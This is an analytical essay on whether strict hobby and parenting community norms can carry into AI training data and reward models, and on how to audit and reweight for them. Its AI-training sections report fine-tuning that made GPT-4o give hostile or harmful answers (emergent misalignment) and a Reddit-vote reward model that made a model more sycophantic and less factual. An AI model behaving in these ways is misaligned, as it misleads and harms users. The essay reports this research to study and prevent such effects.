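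Hamsters gnawed the wire in cages of every size, but those in small cages did it more often and for longer. Those in small cages also climbed onto the roofs of their shelters more, possibly because they wanted more room. Wheel running didn't differ significantly. According to the Animal Welfare Institute's summary of the paper, hamsters spent 58%, 74%, 63% and 70% of their active time in the wheel, from the smallest cage to the largest. Fischer and colleagues concluded that welfare seemed better with at least 10,000 cm², which is twice the minimum that charities now recommend.

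This is decent evidence that more space helps, but it doesn't identify a minimum, because no cage was large enough to stop the gnawing. It also doesn't resolve the hobbyists' argument over 80 × 50 cm cages (4,000 cm²) and 100 × 50 cm cages (5,000 cm²), because the experiment tested nothing between 2,500 and 5,000 cm². The results would look the same whether welfare improved sharply at 3,000 cm² or at 4,900. Even if the experiment had included a 4,000 cm² cage, a difference from 5,000 might have been hard to detect with only about 15 animals per cage size (assuming equal groups). The animals were also all female Syrian hamsters, whereas the Mumsnet owner had a dwarf hamster.

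Bedding depth may matter as much as floor size. *The influence of bedding depth on behaviour in golden hamsters (Mesocricetus auratus)* (Hauzenberger, Gebhardt-Henrich and Steiger, 2006) found significantly more wire-gnawing in hamsters with 10 cm of bedding than in those with more. All the hamsters with 40 or 80 cm dug burrows and lived in them, and those with 80 cm never gnawed the wire. Even the largest floor in Fischer's experiment did not stop the gnawing. But these results don't show that deep bedding makes up for a small floor, because Fischer's team kept the litter depth constant.

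*Burrowing for answers* (Fox and Neville, 2024), a survey of 548 owners, supports the same conclusion. Owners reported more bar-biting when the bedding was shallower, when they handled the hamster often and when they used hamster balls. These are only associations, and owners may handle a hamster more because it is restless. *Happy hamsters?* found in an experiment that enrichment made hamsters respond more optimistically to mildly ambiguous signals. Those hamsters lived in cages of 56 × 38 cm, less than half the charities' minimum.

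A community that competes over floor area may therefore have picked the easiest thing to compare rather than the most important. In a photograph, an enclosure's length is easier to see than the depth of its bedding. The PDSA's recommended bedding depth of at least 25 cm is also untested. It falls between the 10 cm at which hamsters did badly and the 40 cm that let them burrow.

### How independent the experts are

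Several expert sources now give 100 × 50 cm, but they did not all arrive at it independently. PDSA took the figure from the German association. Vet Help Direct, a British veterinary advice site, reports that the charity Blue Cross adopted the same guideline. The site recommends it too, though it notes that there is limited evidence on how much space a hamster needs. It also thanks a member of The Hamster Forum for getting in touch about the updated guidelines. The member was right that the guidelines had changed, but the site's agreement with hobbyists adds little evidence for the figure if a hobbyist prompted it.

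Other research tends to use the same standard. Bläske, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of small mammal pet supplies offered in German retail*, found that 59.1% of 208 cage models had less than 5,000 cm² of floor. They classed those cages as bad for welfare based on the German association's guideline. They also note that several authors had called most commercial cages too small without giving precise figures or measurements.

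Experts agree much more about the general problem. *What Are the Most Prevalent Welfare Issues for Pet Small Mammals?* surveyed 46 people, nearly all of them vets or veterinary nurses. Housing size was the most pressing concern for almost every species, according to dvm360's *Prioritizing welfare*. That supports the hobbyists' complaint about pet-shop cages but not any particular cage size. At the low end, NC3Rs' *Housing and husbandry*, a British guide for laboratories, gives 800 cm² as the European legal minimum for keeping adult hamsters. Laboratories have to weigh welfare against cost and scientific needs, so their minimum is a poor guide to what a pet should have.

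A moderator in the 2018 thread said the RSPCA had removed 80 × 50 cm from its advice because there wasn't enough research to support it. In July 2024 a campaigner asked about this and posted what was presented as an exact copy of the reply. In the reply, as quoted in Emma S (2024), *RSPCA have went back on their word*, the charity said it gave no sizes on its website because there had been no evidence for a minimum when it wrote the advice. It was aware of newer research and would consider adding some sizes, but it already used 100 × 50 × 50 cm for a Syrian and 80 × 50 × 50 cm for a single dwarf hamster in its licensing conditions and its advice to adopters.

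This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because someone deciding whether a family may adopt a hamster needs a cutoff, even if the evidence would support several. A precise minimum can be a sensible convention, like a speed limit, as long as nobody mistakes it for a measurement. If the quoted reply is accurate, the 85 cm enclosure that a hamster group condemned on Mumsnet would have met the RSPCA's minimum length.

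Asking experts separately, before they see anyone else's figure, would give better evidence of independent agreement. *Developing guidelines for pet rat housing through expert consultation* did something like this for rats. Thirteen experts rated photographs of 12 cages, and for most cages their ratings were acceptably consistent. The measure of consistency, Cronbach's alpha, captures whether ratings rise and fall together, so it can be high even if one expert scores everything two points lower than another. A hamster version should therefore also ask each expert for the smallest cage they consider acceptable, and report how widely the answers vary.

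### A minimum without a source

A number can also appear to have a source's support when it doesn't. In January 2025 a reader complained on *Talk:Hamster cage*, the discussion page for Wikipedia's article, that the article's minimum cage size of 5,000 or 6,000 cm² didn't match the source it cited. The source, a pet-care website, gave 24 × 12 inches, or about 1,858 cm², roughly a third of the article's figure.

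Four months later an editor, apparently the same forum member whom Vet Help Direct thanked, replaced the references with ones to animal charities and pointed to an article on The Hamster Forum that collects the charities' figures. The new references support 100 × 50 cm, so the edit fixed the original problem. But a developer who found the same figure on a forum, a veterinary site and Wikipedia might count them as three independent sources, even though one enthusiast contributed to at least two.

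A March 2026 copy of the article *Hamster cage* has a subtler mismatch. A statement that hamsters are less stressed in larger cages directly follows the 100 × 50 cm minimum. The source cited is Kuhnen (1999). *The effect of cage size and enrichment on core temperature* concluded that cages of 825 cm² and larger are more appropriate than cages of 363 cm² and smaller. The statement is true, but 825 cm² is about a sixth of the 5,000 cm² minimum that the statement appears to support.

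### Dissent, cost and settling among hamster keepers

Hobbyists differ a good deal in how they treat dissent. The group described on Mumsnet frowned on a cage that was 15 cm too short. In *Cage Minimums*, by contrast, the moderator explained that the forum recommended no size because hamsters differ. Another member started with an 80 × 50 cm cage and moved to a larger one if the hamster showed signs of stress, which is arguably a better rule than any fixed number. The Wikipedia editor also removed a claim that barred cages are bad for hamsters, arguing that they are better ventilated and can be easier for disabled owners to manage. An enthusiast who relaxes one standard while defending another is probably not just trying to be stricter than everyone else.

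The hobby guide deals less well with the practical burdens on owners. It suggests homemade enclosures but has nothing for an owner who lacks the space for one. In a survey of 723 British owners of rabbits and rodents, including 163 with hamsters, more than a third said they didn't have enough room at home for larger housing (Carroll, Taylor and colleagues, 2025, *Small mammal owners’ experiences of housing challenges and animal welfare*). The respondents came through Facebook advertisements and owners' groups, so they were probably keener than the average owner.

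The charities' figure seems to have settled at 100 × 50 cm, but the hobby guide's has not. The guide tells readers always to aim above the minimum, and if everyone did, the minimum would soon seem too small. Even so, its 1,550 square inches for Syrians, the highest figure in the series, equals the 10,000 cm² of Fischer's largest cage, so it has better support than the 450 square inches did. The guide's 1,000 square inches for the other species has less support. *Preliminary investigation into the housing of dwarf hamsters* (Hedley, Pettitt and Abeyesinghe, 2023) suggests that small cages probably harm dwarf hamsters too, but it had to infer this from Syrians and called for research on the right size.

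The rise in hamster standards therefore looks like a mixture of better knowledge and escalation. Experiments support the general move to larger cages, and the early hobby figures were conventions not based on research. The scorn for an 85 cm cage looks most like escalation, since no experiment has compared it with a 100 cm one.

### Parents managing type 1 diabetes

Cage standards are hard to judge partly because nobody agrees on how to measure a hamster's welfare. Outcomes are easier to measure in type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin, because a blood test called HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. *Low-carbohydrate diets for type 1 diabetes mellitus* (Turton, Raab and Rooney, 2018) gives the main clinical target as 7.0% or less. Many patients miss this target, and only 20% of children get below even 7.5%, according to *Diet and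 Glycemic Index in Children with Type 1 Diabetes*.

TypeOneGrit is a Facebook group for people who manage type 1 diabetes with a very-low-carbohydrate diet, following a book by the doctor Richard Bernstein. In *Management of Type 1 Diabetes With a Very Low-Carbohydrate Diet*, Lennerz, Barton and colleagues (2018) surveyed its members and analysed 316 responses, 131 from parents of children with the disease. They checked some answers with doctors and medical records. Respondents ate an average of 36 g of carbohydrate a day, about 5% of their calories, compared with the roughly 45% that the American Diabetes Association recommended, as *The Endocrinologist* (2018) noted.

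The members' average HbA1c was 5.67%, far below the target. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that only seven had gone to hospital because of diabetes in the previous year, four of them for ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood) and two for low blood sugar.

The people who answered the survey may not be typical of everyone who tried the diet. Medical Xpress' *Very-low-carb diet shows promise in type 1 diabetes* (2018) describes the group's members as committed to the diet, and notes that Bernstein was a co-author of the study. Families who tried the diet and gave up had little reason to stay in the group. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 families try it. It works well for 300, who average an HbA1c of 5.7% and stay in the group. The other 700 average 7.5% and leave. A survey of the group would find an average of 5.7%, although the average for everyone who tried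 the diet was 0.3 × 5.7 + 0.7 × 7.5, or about 7.0%.

Self-selection matters less for a more modest claim. In *Is Exceptional Control of Type 1 Diabetes Possible with a Low-Carbohydrate Diet?*, Ludwig, one of the researchers, argues that an observational study is the right first step for documenting something that most diabetes professionals thought didn't exist. That seems correct, because a few hundred successes, however unusual the people, are enough to refute the view that nobody can achieve such control, although they can't show that an average family would.

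Clinicians had several objections. Mayer-Davis, Laffel and Buse, three academic specialists in nutrition and diabetes, published a reply to the study. According to ASweetLife, a magazine for people with diabetes, parents' own clinicians often tell them that children need carbohydrates for growth and brain development, that the diet could cause dangerously low blood sugar, and that nobody knows its long-term effects.

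A study that recruited through clinics gives a partial check on these. *Low-Carbohydrate Diet among Children with Type 1 Diabetes* (2021) approached the families of 1,040 children at three centres, and 624 responded. It compared the 36 children who were on a low-carbohydrate diet, a looser one than TypeOneGrit's, with similar children who weren't:

| | Low-carbohydrate diet | Comparison group | p-value |
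|---|---|---|---|
| HbA1c | 6.3% | 6.7% | 0.11 |
| Time with blood sugar in the target range | 74% | 67% | 0.02 |
| Time with low blood sugar | 8% | 5% | 0.05 |

(The HbA1c figures are converted from the study's units.) Height and weight did not differ, which is mildly reassuring about growth. Low blood sugar looks like a more serious worry, since the difference amounts to about 40 extra minutes a day. With only 36 children on the diet, the study could have missed a real difference in HbA1c or growth.

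The question was still open years later. A 2024 review of 17 studies in adults, *Low carbohydrate diets, glycaemic control, enablers, and barriers*, found the evidence on HbA1c inconclusive. Azova, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Patient, family and provider experiences with a very low-carbohydrate approach*, still described the research as limited and mentioned concerns about safety and whether people can keep the diet up. They also recruited through TypeOneGrit, so their study has the same self-selection problem. A trial at Boston Children's Hospital compares the diet with a standard one, but only in adults aged 18 to 40.

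TypeOneGrit has a demanding norm and impressive results, and there is no evidence that the norm escalated. The diet came from a doctor's book, not from members outdoing one another, and there is no record of the limit tightening over time. Contamination would still be dangerous here. Members took less insulin than average, which is part of how the diet works. If a parent followed a model's advice to cut a child's carbohydrates to 36 g a day, and the advice didn't mention reducing insulin, the child's blood sugar could fall dangerously low. Families may not catch the omission, because only 39% of those in the clinic study who tried the diet had consulted their diabetes specialist about it.

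### The case for strict communities

Before researchers had studied them, TypeOneGrit's members reached a level of blood sugar control that most professionals had thought impossible. Enthusiasts have time to experiment and a strong reason to care about the result. They can be ahead of official advice for years, so removing their standards from a dataset because few other people share them may remove the best advice in it.

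Strict communities also push back against people who profit from low standards. Hill (2021), a columnist for *Practical Fishkeeping*, argues that cheap 25-litre aquariums taught newcomers to aim for the bare minimum. Shops that refused to sell a customer an unsuitable tank lost the sale to a competitor, so many stopped objecting. Hill offers no data, but the argument is a reminder that lenient norms have social causes too. In Hill's account, the person asking for better met with hostility. Hamster owners have a similar grievance. In the survey by Carroll and colleagues, 84.3% of respondents disagreed that pet shops sell suitable housing. Ordinary owners' sense of what is normal may partly reflect what shops stock.

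The best counterargument is that some people can't comply. Someone renting a single room may be unable to meet a standard that a homeowner meets with a trip to Ikea, and a diet that requires planning every meal is harder for a parent who works nights. Time seems to be less of an obstacle for cages. Only 1.3% of Carroll's respondents said they lacked the time to work out which housing was suitable, while lack of space was a much more common problem.

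Some people who can't meet a standard will decide not to get a hamster, which may be a good outcome, but others already have one. Two thirds of the owners in Fox and Neville's survey had never taken their hamster to a vet, and fewer than half of Carroll's respondents felt able to ask a professional about housing, so a forum may be their only source of advice. A beginner who leaves after a scolding over 15 cm of floor may never learn about deep bedding, which takes up no extra floor and is supported by an experiment.

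## Testing whether a trained model has absorbed the norm

A comparison by van Nuenen suggests that language models don't simply copy the advice given in communities they learned from, such as r/relationship_advice. Van Nuenen gave four models the text of 11,565 posts from the subreddit, with no instructions, and compared each reply with the post's highest-scoring substantial comment.

The main measure is a leave ratio. A program counts words about leaving, such as "divorce", "dump" and "run", and words about staying, such as "work on", "communicate" and "compromise", then divides the number of leaving words by the total of both. A reply with two leaving words and one staying word scores 0.67. Van Nuenen also calculated the ratio for the 153 high-consensus posts, where the comments most favoured leaving.

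| Source of advice | Leave ratio, all posts | Leave ratio, high-consensus posts |
|---|---|---|
| Top comments | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

Every model was milder than the subreddit, and the gap was widest where the commenters agreed most. Van Nuenen takes this to mean that the models hold back however clear the case is. But part of the widening comes from choosing posts whose comments were full of words about leaving. The top comment is one of those comments, so its score was bound to be high, while the models' replies were not selected in this way.

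Another of van Nuenen's comparisons avoids this problem. All four models independently classified the situation as harmful in 891 posts. On these posts, the top comments scored 0.64 and the models averaged 0.39, compared with a model average of 0.28 on posts that no model classified as harmful. So the models were harsher in clear cases, but they were still milder than the top comments by 0.25, about the same gap as across all posts.

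A model can be milder than the subreddit and still be stricter than most people. Van Nuenen chose r/relationship_advice because its norms are unusually concentrated, and did not ask ordinary people about the same posts. If their advice would have scored 0.15, all four models would be too ready to recommend leaving, and the subreddit could be one reason. The results are evidence against a model copying the forum wholesale, but they don't rule out a weaker influence.

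### Knowing a norm without applying it

The models also seem to have learned more of the subreddit's norm than their default responses show. When van Nuenen told them to respond to 500 posts as a commenter on r/relationship_advice would, the gap in leaving language shrank by 38% and the gap in hedging by 48%. If the leave-ratio gap on those posts was about 0.28, as it was overall, around 0.17 remained. DeepSeek produced "DUMP HER", while GPT-4.1-nano's replies were still sympathetic and hedged.

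A model that can give harsher advice on request but doesn't do so by default has learned something about the norm without applying it to everyone. Van Nuenen thinks safety training is the most likely reason for the cautious default, but the study can't separate its effect from those of the training data mix or general training as an assistant. The models also may not have learned the norm from the subreddit's own posts. Its users' readiness to recommend break-ups is a well-known joke, and a model could have picked it up from complaints about Reddit elsewhere.

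The imitation was also poor in one respect. Van Nuenen compared language that authorises action, such as "you can leave", with language that only affirms or sympathises. The subreddit used about five times as much authorising language as affirming or sympathetic language, while the models used about four times as much affirming or sympathetic language as authorising language. Asking the models to imitate the subreddit widened this gap by 77%. An auditor who uses such a prompt to test what a model knows may therefore get a partial caricature, and a failed imitation can't prove that the model never learned the norm.

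All four models are small or inexpensive, and larger models might imitate the forum better or have different defaults. The word lists are also crude. "You can't stay with him" counts as staying language, and a long reply that discusses both options will tend to score near the middle even if it ends by recommending a break-up. Van Nuenen used word lists partly to avoid having one language model judge another. That is reasonable for a comparison this large, but human coders would be better for a few hundred answers about hamster cages.

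### A fault that arrives through the votes

A model might also acquire a forum's habits without training on any of its posts, if the forum's votes trained the reward model. Scott and Roberts (2026), in *KARMA*, ran an experiment that bears on this:

1. They collected about 400,000 comments on 80,000 Reddit posts from 14,000 communities, and removed the subreddit names, dates and authors.
2. They labelled a comment as rewarding if its score was at least 40% of its parent comment's score. A reply to a comment with 50 points therefore needed 20.
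3. They trained a Llama model with one billion parameters to predict the label from the comment and the surrounding conversation. It was right about 71% of the time on comments it had not seen.
4. They used its predictions as the reward for training six other models with PPO.

They carried out the last step in two ways. In one version, the six models practised on ordinary chatbot conversations and saw no Reddit text. In the other, they practised on Reddit conversations. Scott and Roberts then tested them on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model resists popular misconceptions. Scores closer to zero are better:

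| Model | Before training | Reddit reward, ordinary chats | Reddit reward, Reddit conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon 7B | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| LLaMA 8B | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia 70M | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 1B | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

Scott and Roberts report that factuality fell in every condition, but their figures show that it rose in the three Pythia models after training on Reddit conversations. It fell in the other three models after the same training, and in all six after training on ordinary chats.

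The ordinary-chat results matter more here because those models got worse without ever seeing the forum text. Scott and Roberts conclude that the reward itself is at fault. They considered whether the training had damaged the models' knowledge, but scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by no more than 0.01 in this version. However, they did not train any models with a reward from another source, so any small, imperfect reward model might have lowered the TruthfulQA scores, even one that had not learned from Reddit.

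Even so, deleting a forum's posts from the training text may not remove its influence. If the developer has also trained a reward model on votes, as with SHP or WorldPM, the model can still learn the forum's preferences through that reward model. Checking the model's tone wouldn't be enough to detect them either. Of the six models trained on ordinary chats, five became less toxic while getting worse at resisting misconceptions. A model could likewise apply a strict norm in a kind and patient tone.

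Scott and Roberts also trained a reward model that saw each comment's subreddit and posting time. It predicted Reddit's votes better, scoring 0.772 against 0.750 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. But when they used it to train Falcon 1B, Falcon became more toxic and more sycophantic (ready to agree with users whatever the facts) than it had been before any of this training. Pythia 1B became less toxic and less sycophantic, but slightly worse at recognising humour.

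Their explanation is that the reward model used the subreddit and the time as shortcuts and learned less about the comments themselves. This is plausible, but two small models are weak evidence for it. Either way, a reward model that predicts a forum's votes more accurately isn't necessarily better for training a chatbot.

### Parents, pets and chatbots

Studies of caregiving advice come closer to the subject, but none measures contamination. In *Reinforcing intensive motherhood*, Xiu, Sun and Zhang (2025) had GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 rate, from 0 to 100, how responsible a mother, a father or a parent of unspecified sex was for each of 69 infant-care tasks. Mothers averaged 92.1, unspecified parents 90.8 and fathers 88.7. The difference between mothers and fathers was statistically significant, but the difference between mothers and unspecified parents was not (p = 0.07).

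This is evidence of a modest gender gap, but much weaker evidence that the models hold parents to an excessive standard, because Xiu and colleagues did not ask people to rate the same tasks. Most people might also give a score near 90 for feeding a baby and keeping it safe. The study also did not examine the training data. Ishizuka found that ordinary American parents already favour intensive parenting, so a model could learn that ideal from almost anywhere.

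The study is more useful as a guide to designing a test. Both models also completed a questionnaire about gender equality and averaged 6.73 out of 7, where 7 is the most egalitarian score, yet they assigned more responsibility to mothers than to fathers. A model asked whether it respects different ways of keeping hamsters would probably give an equally agreeable answer, so an auditor should ask it to judge specific cages.

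The models also gave scores 3.4 points higher when asked what a caregiver should do than when asked what the caregiver does. That difference is as large as the gap between mothers and fathers, so a test of two models, like a survey of owners, has to ask about the ideal cage and the acceptable cage separately.

Some people turn to chatbots to get away from a community's standards. Sharmin and Afrin (2026), in *Avoiding Social Judgment, Seeking Privacy*, surveyed 109 mothers, most of them South Asian. When asked whether they avoided asking questions in Facebook parenting groups for fear of "mom-shaming" and preferred chatbots, 41.3% said yes and another 22.9% said "maybe". One mother wanted help with losing her temper but feared that the group would call her a horrible person. The question combined avoiding the groups with preferring chatbots, so we can't tell how many mothers do only one.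 Sharmin and Afrin also recruited mainly through Facebook groups, so they may have missed mothers who had left Facebook.

The mothers don't seem to regard chatbots as a full replacement for people. *Beyond Judgment* (Sharmin and Ratna, 2026) reports that over half of the 107 mothers in a companion survey valued human warmth more. But contamination would be especially hard on the mothers who do leave the group. A mother who expects neutral advice could receive the group's standard again, without the other members who might have disagreed with it. The chatbot's gentle tone might also make the standard harder to recognise as one group's opinion.

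Most tests of health chatbots would miss an absorbed norm. Freed and Mishevska (2026), in *Postpartum Sense-Making and AI in a Fragmented Care System*, argue that accuracy and safety are not enough, because a chatbot also influences whether a new mother sees an experience as normal or as a reason to seek care. They cite an evaluation in which ChatGPT-5 answered 97.5% of multiple-choice questions about postpartum depression correctly. A model could score that well and still tell too many mothers that ordinary tiredness is a warning sign, or too few that their symptoms need attention. Freed and Mishevska identify a real gap, though they support it with argument and not an experiment.

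Tests of pet advice have the same gap. *Accuracy and Completeness of AI Chatbots (ChatGPT-4o vs. Gemini 2.5 Pro)* covers 21 questions about leopard geckos but does not score strictness. Both chatbots were generally accurate and made no dangerous errors, but their answers were far shorter when they received all the questions in one chat. ChatGPT's average fell from 136 words to 12, and Gemini's from 377 to 64. Answer length could affect a strictness score, because a 12-word answer may have room for a minimum cage size but not for a caveat that the evidence is thin. Two models being compared therefore need to receive the questions in the same format.

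*PetQA* (Kim, Ham and colleagues, 2026) compared eighteen models' answers with those of verified vets, using questions that Korean dog and cat owners had posted online. GPT-4.1 agreed best with the vets on the text questions, scoring 0.569 for factuality. An AI judge that did not see the vets' answers gave it an average of 4.88 out of 5 for helpfulness. A judge with no outside reference can evidently give a high rating to an answer that only partly matches an expert's. If the judge had also absorbed the escalated norm, it could rate overly strict answers highly in the same way. About three fifths of the text questions asked for a diagnosis, so the vets' answers are only a partial measure of everyday standards of care.

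Readers may not notice a problem in a model's answers. Griot and Ward (2026), in *Perceptions of ChatGPT- and veterinarian-generated responses to pet owners’ medical questions*, showed 201 people answers to two questions from r/AskVet. Participants preferred GPT-4o's answers to a vet's 68% of the time, and 88% trusted GPT-4o's answers, while 80% trusted the vet's. The largest difference was in perceived empathy. Griot and Ward did not check whether the answers were accurate, and one vet's replies to two questions can't represent the profession.

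No study seems to have traced a hobby or caregiving norm from a forum to a deployed model. Existing work covers separate parts of that path, usually for other norms.

### How far a narrow norm could spread

A model that learns a hamster forum's standard might apply it only to hamsters, or it might also become more demanding about rabbits, babies and unrelated matters such as returning library books on time. The closest evidence comes from *Assert, don't describe* (Brazilek and Dunn, 2026), an experiment on animal-welfare writing. One of the researchers is at an organisation that works to make AI more compassionate.

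The researchers wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals, 100 for each of ten features, such as moral language or certainty. Both passages in a pair cover the same scene, but only one has the feature. In one pair, the first passage describes freeing an animal from a ventilation shaft as a moral duty, and the second describes it as a protocol. For each feature, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on the 100 passages that had it and another copy on the 100 that lacked it. They repeated this with five random seeds on both Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B.

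The test used 50 questions, each with two prepared answers. One answer favours animal welfare, and the other acknowledges the concern but reaches a different conclusion. The score is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to the first answer minus the average for the second, so a higher score means a stronger preference for the pro-welfare answer. The paired answers share nearly all their vocabulary about animals, which makes it harder for a model to score well just by recognising familiar words.

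These are some of the differences between training on passages with a feature and training on passages without it:

| Feature of the passages | Effect on Llama 3.2 1B | Effect on Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |

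Each set of 100 passages contains only about 14,000 characters, or a few pages. The measurable effect of so little text makes it more plausible that a forum's posts could affect a model. But the models received those pages by themselves at the end of training. In an ordinary training run, a forum's posts would be mixed with a vast amount of other text, some of it contradicting them.

Testing the original model also keeps an auditor from mistaking a difference between two fine-tuned models for an increase over the original. Before fine-tuning, Llama scored 0.774. The moral passages raised its score to 0.891, and the figures imply that the neutral ones lowered it to about 0.717. About a third of the 0.174 difference therefore came from neutral text weakening a tendency the model already had. Passages that made confident claims left Llama slightly below its original score, and those that made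 tentative claims left it much lower. Without testing the original model, an auditor could conclude that strict posts made one model stricter when milder posts had made the other more lenient.

The questions covered ten areas, including pets, fishing and laboratory research, so the effect went beyond the scenes in the passages. But all the questions concerned animals, and the passages covered a wide range of animal topics, so the experiment can't show whether text about hamsters alone would affect advice about cattle, let alone advice about children.

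The effects of narrow training sometimes spread much further. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to some questions unrelated to code. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the wider effect disappeared.

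Asking for a large cage is very different from sabotage, so training on a strict cage-size norm may not spread to other behaviour in the same way. But the result with the security class suggests that the apparent reason for a behaviour matters as well as the behaviour itself. A model that learns "enthusiasts in this group expect 100 cm" may carry less over to other subjects than one that learns to scold anybody with an 85 cm cage. Nobody appears to have tested this with a care norm.

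### Training matched models

The clearest test of cause is to train the same model with and without the community's data. For a hamster forum, it could work as follows:

1. Start two models from the same checkpoint, with the same settings and the same other data.
2. Give one the forum's posts or votes. Give the other an equal amount of hamster material from elsewhere.
3. Ask both the questions that an ordinary owner would ask, without mentioning a forum.
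4. Have people place the answers on the strictness scale without knowing which model wrote them.
5. Ask about other subjects too, some close to hamsters and some far away.
6. Repeat the training with several random seeds, and test the original checkpoint for comparison.

The second step needs replacement material because deleting the forum's posts alone would also remove much of the model's information about hamsters. The model might then give vaguer answers, which coders could mistake for lenient ones. The replacement should not come from a group with its own unusual standard. A more precise test would train both models on the forum's posts but change "100 cm" to "80 cm" for one of them. Any difference would then come from the number, not from the forum's style or the other information in its posts.

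The results might look like this, with invented figures for the share of strict answers:

| Subject | Without the forum's data | With the forum's data | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamster cages | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| Rabbit hutches and fish tanks | 25% | 29% | +4 |
| Wedding etiquette and late rent | 20% | 21% | +1 |

If these differences are larger than chance would produce, the forum's data made the model stricter about cages, and the effect spread somewhat to other pets. If every row had instead risen by 10 points, the model would have become more demanding or more blunt in general, and the remedy would have to cover much more than hamster posts.

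The number of questions depends on the smallest difference worth finding. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40%, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each model needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 350 prompts.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% would take about 1,370 prompts, nearly four times as many. Showing that strictness rose more on cages than on an unrelated subject also takes more prompts, because both changes are uncertain. If about 20% of the answers on the unrelated subject are strict, detecting a 10-point difference between the two changes takes roughly 600 prompts per model on each subject.

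The formula assumes independent answers, so each prompt should be a different question. If an auditor instead asks 10 questions 35 times each, and two answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 350 answers carry only as much information as 350 / (1 + 34 × 0.5), or about 19, independent ones. The auditor can give both models the same questions, which usually makes the comparison more sensitive if the analysis pairs the answers.

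Testing on more prompts can't make up for having only one pair of models, because two training runs on identical data can differ by chance. If chance moves a model's share of strict answers by about 4 points (one standard deviation), it moves the difference between two models by about 5.7 points. Averaging over five pairs reduces this to about 2.5 points. Brazilek and Dunn's five seeds are therefore a sensible minimum, though still few if the effect is small.

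Training a large model ten times from scratch would cost far too much for a question about hamsters. An auditor can instead run the test on the fine-tuning or preference stage of a small open model, which is affordable but may exaggerate the effect. In Brazilek and Dunn's experiment, the effect of certainty almost vanished in the larger model, although the effect of severe harm did not. A positive result on a small model is therefore a good reason to test the large one, but it doesn't reliably predict what the auditor will find there. The small test would also provide little evidence about what the large model learned in pretraining.

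An auditor who can only question a finished model can't establish what caused its answers, but can test whether it applies a niche community's norm by default. The auditor can ask whether an 85 cm hamster cage is acceptable, first plainly and then with an instruction to answer as a hamster forum would. A survey of ordinary owners provides a comparison. If the plain answers match the owners' and the forum-style answers match the forum's, the model has learned the norm but applies it only when asked to. If the plain answers match the forum's, the model is applying a stricter standard than its users hold, though it could have learned that standard from the German veterinary association.

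### Benchmarks with a forum's answers

Benchmarks such as ELEPHANT use r/AmItheAsshole verdicts as the right answers, so they inherit any escalation in those verdicts and can hide the problem. Suppose the subreddit blames the poster in 60 of 100 stories, and ordinary people would blame the poster in only 50 of those 60 and none of the others. A model that had fully absorbed the subreddit's norm would score 100%, while a model that agreed with ordinary people about every story would score 90%, and all ten of its supposed errors would look like flattery.

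In a matched-model test, contamination would then look like an improvement. The model trained on the subreddit's data would score higher, giving the developer a reason to keep the data. When a benchmark score rises, the developer should therefore check which answers changed. If nearly all the new "correct" answers blame the poster, the model may be flattering users less or may have become harsher than most people, and the score alone can't be used to tell which.

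To test whether a model has absorbed the subreddit's norm, the auditor can ask a sample of people from the target population to judge the stories on which the model and the subreddit disagree. These people should also judge a random selection of the stories on which the two agree, because a model that has absorbed the norm will agree with the subreddit even where both are too harsh.

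## Reweighting the data already held

An auditor who finds that a strict forum has skewed a dataset can try to correct it without collecting anything new. Reweighting changes how much each existing example counts in training, so that each group has the influence the developer wants it to have. An example from a given group gets the weight

w = (the group's share of the target population) / (the group's share of the data).

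In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) borrowed this formula from survey research, where statisticians call the method post-stratification. For example, a pollster who reached too few young people counts each young respondent as more than one person.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 1,000 preference pairs, each comparing a strict answer about hamster cages with a lenient one. Members of a strict enthusiast forum supplied 900 of them, and ordinary owners supplied 100. The developer wants the enthusiasts to have 10% of the influence and ordinary owners 90%.

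| | Forum | Ordinary owners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Pairs the strict answer won | 720 (80%) | 40 (40%) | 760 (76%) |
| Weight | 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11 | 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 | |
| Weighted pairs | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Weighted wins for the strict answer | 80 | 360 | 440 (44%) |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the strict answer's score advantage falls from ln(0.76 / 0.24), or +1.15, to ln(0.44 / 0.56), or −0.24. The change of sign matters because later training can exaggerate the gap. A model that starts from even odds and is fully trained with β = 0.1 would give the strict answer about 8% of the time instead of almost every time.

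The price is that most of the data now hardly counts. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would carry as much information as the weighted data:

n_eff = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (900 × 0.11² + 100 × 9²) ≈ 123.

The developer could do nearly as well by deleting 889 of the forum's pairs and training on the other 111. The standard error of the strict answer's share rises from about 1.3 percentage points to 4.4, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 53%. So the weighted data favors the lenient answer, but the target population could still slightly favor the strict one.

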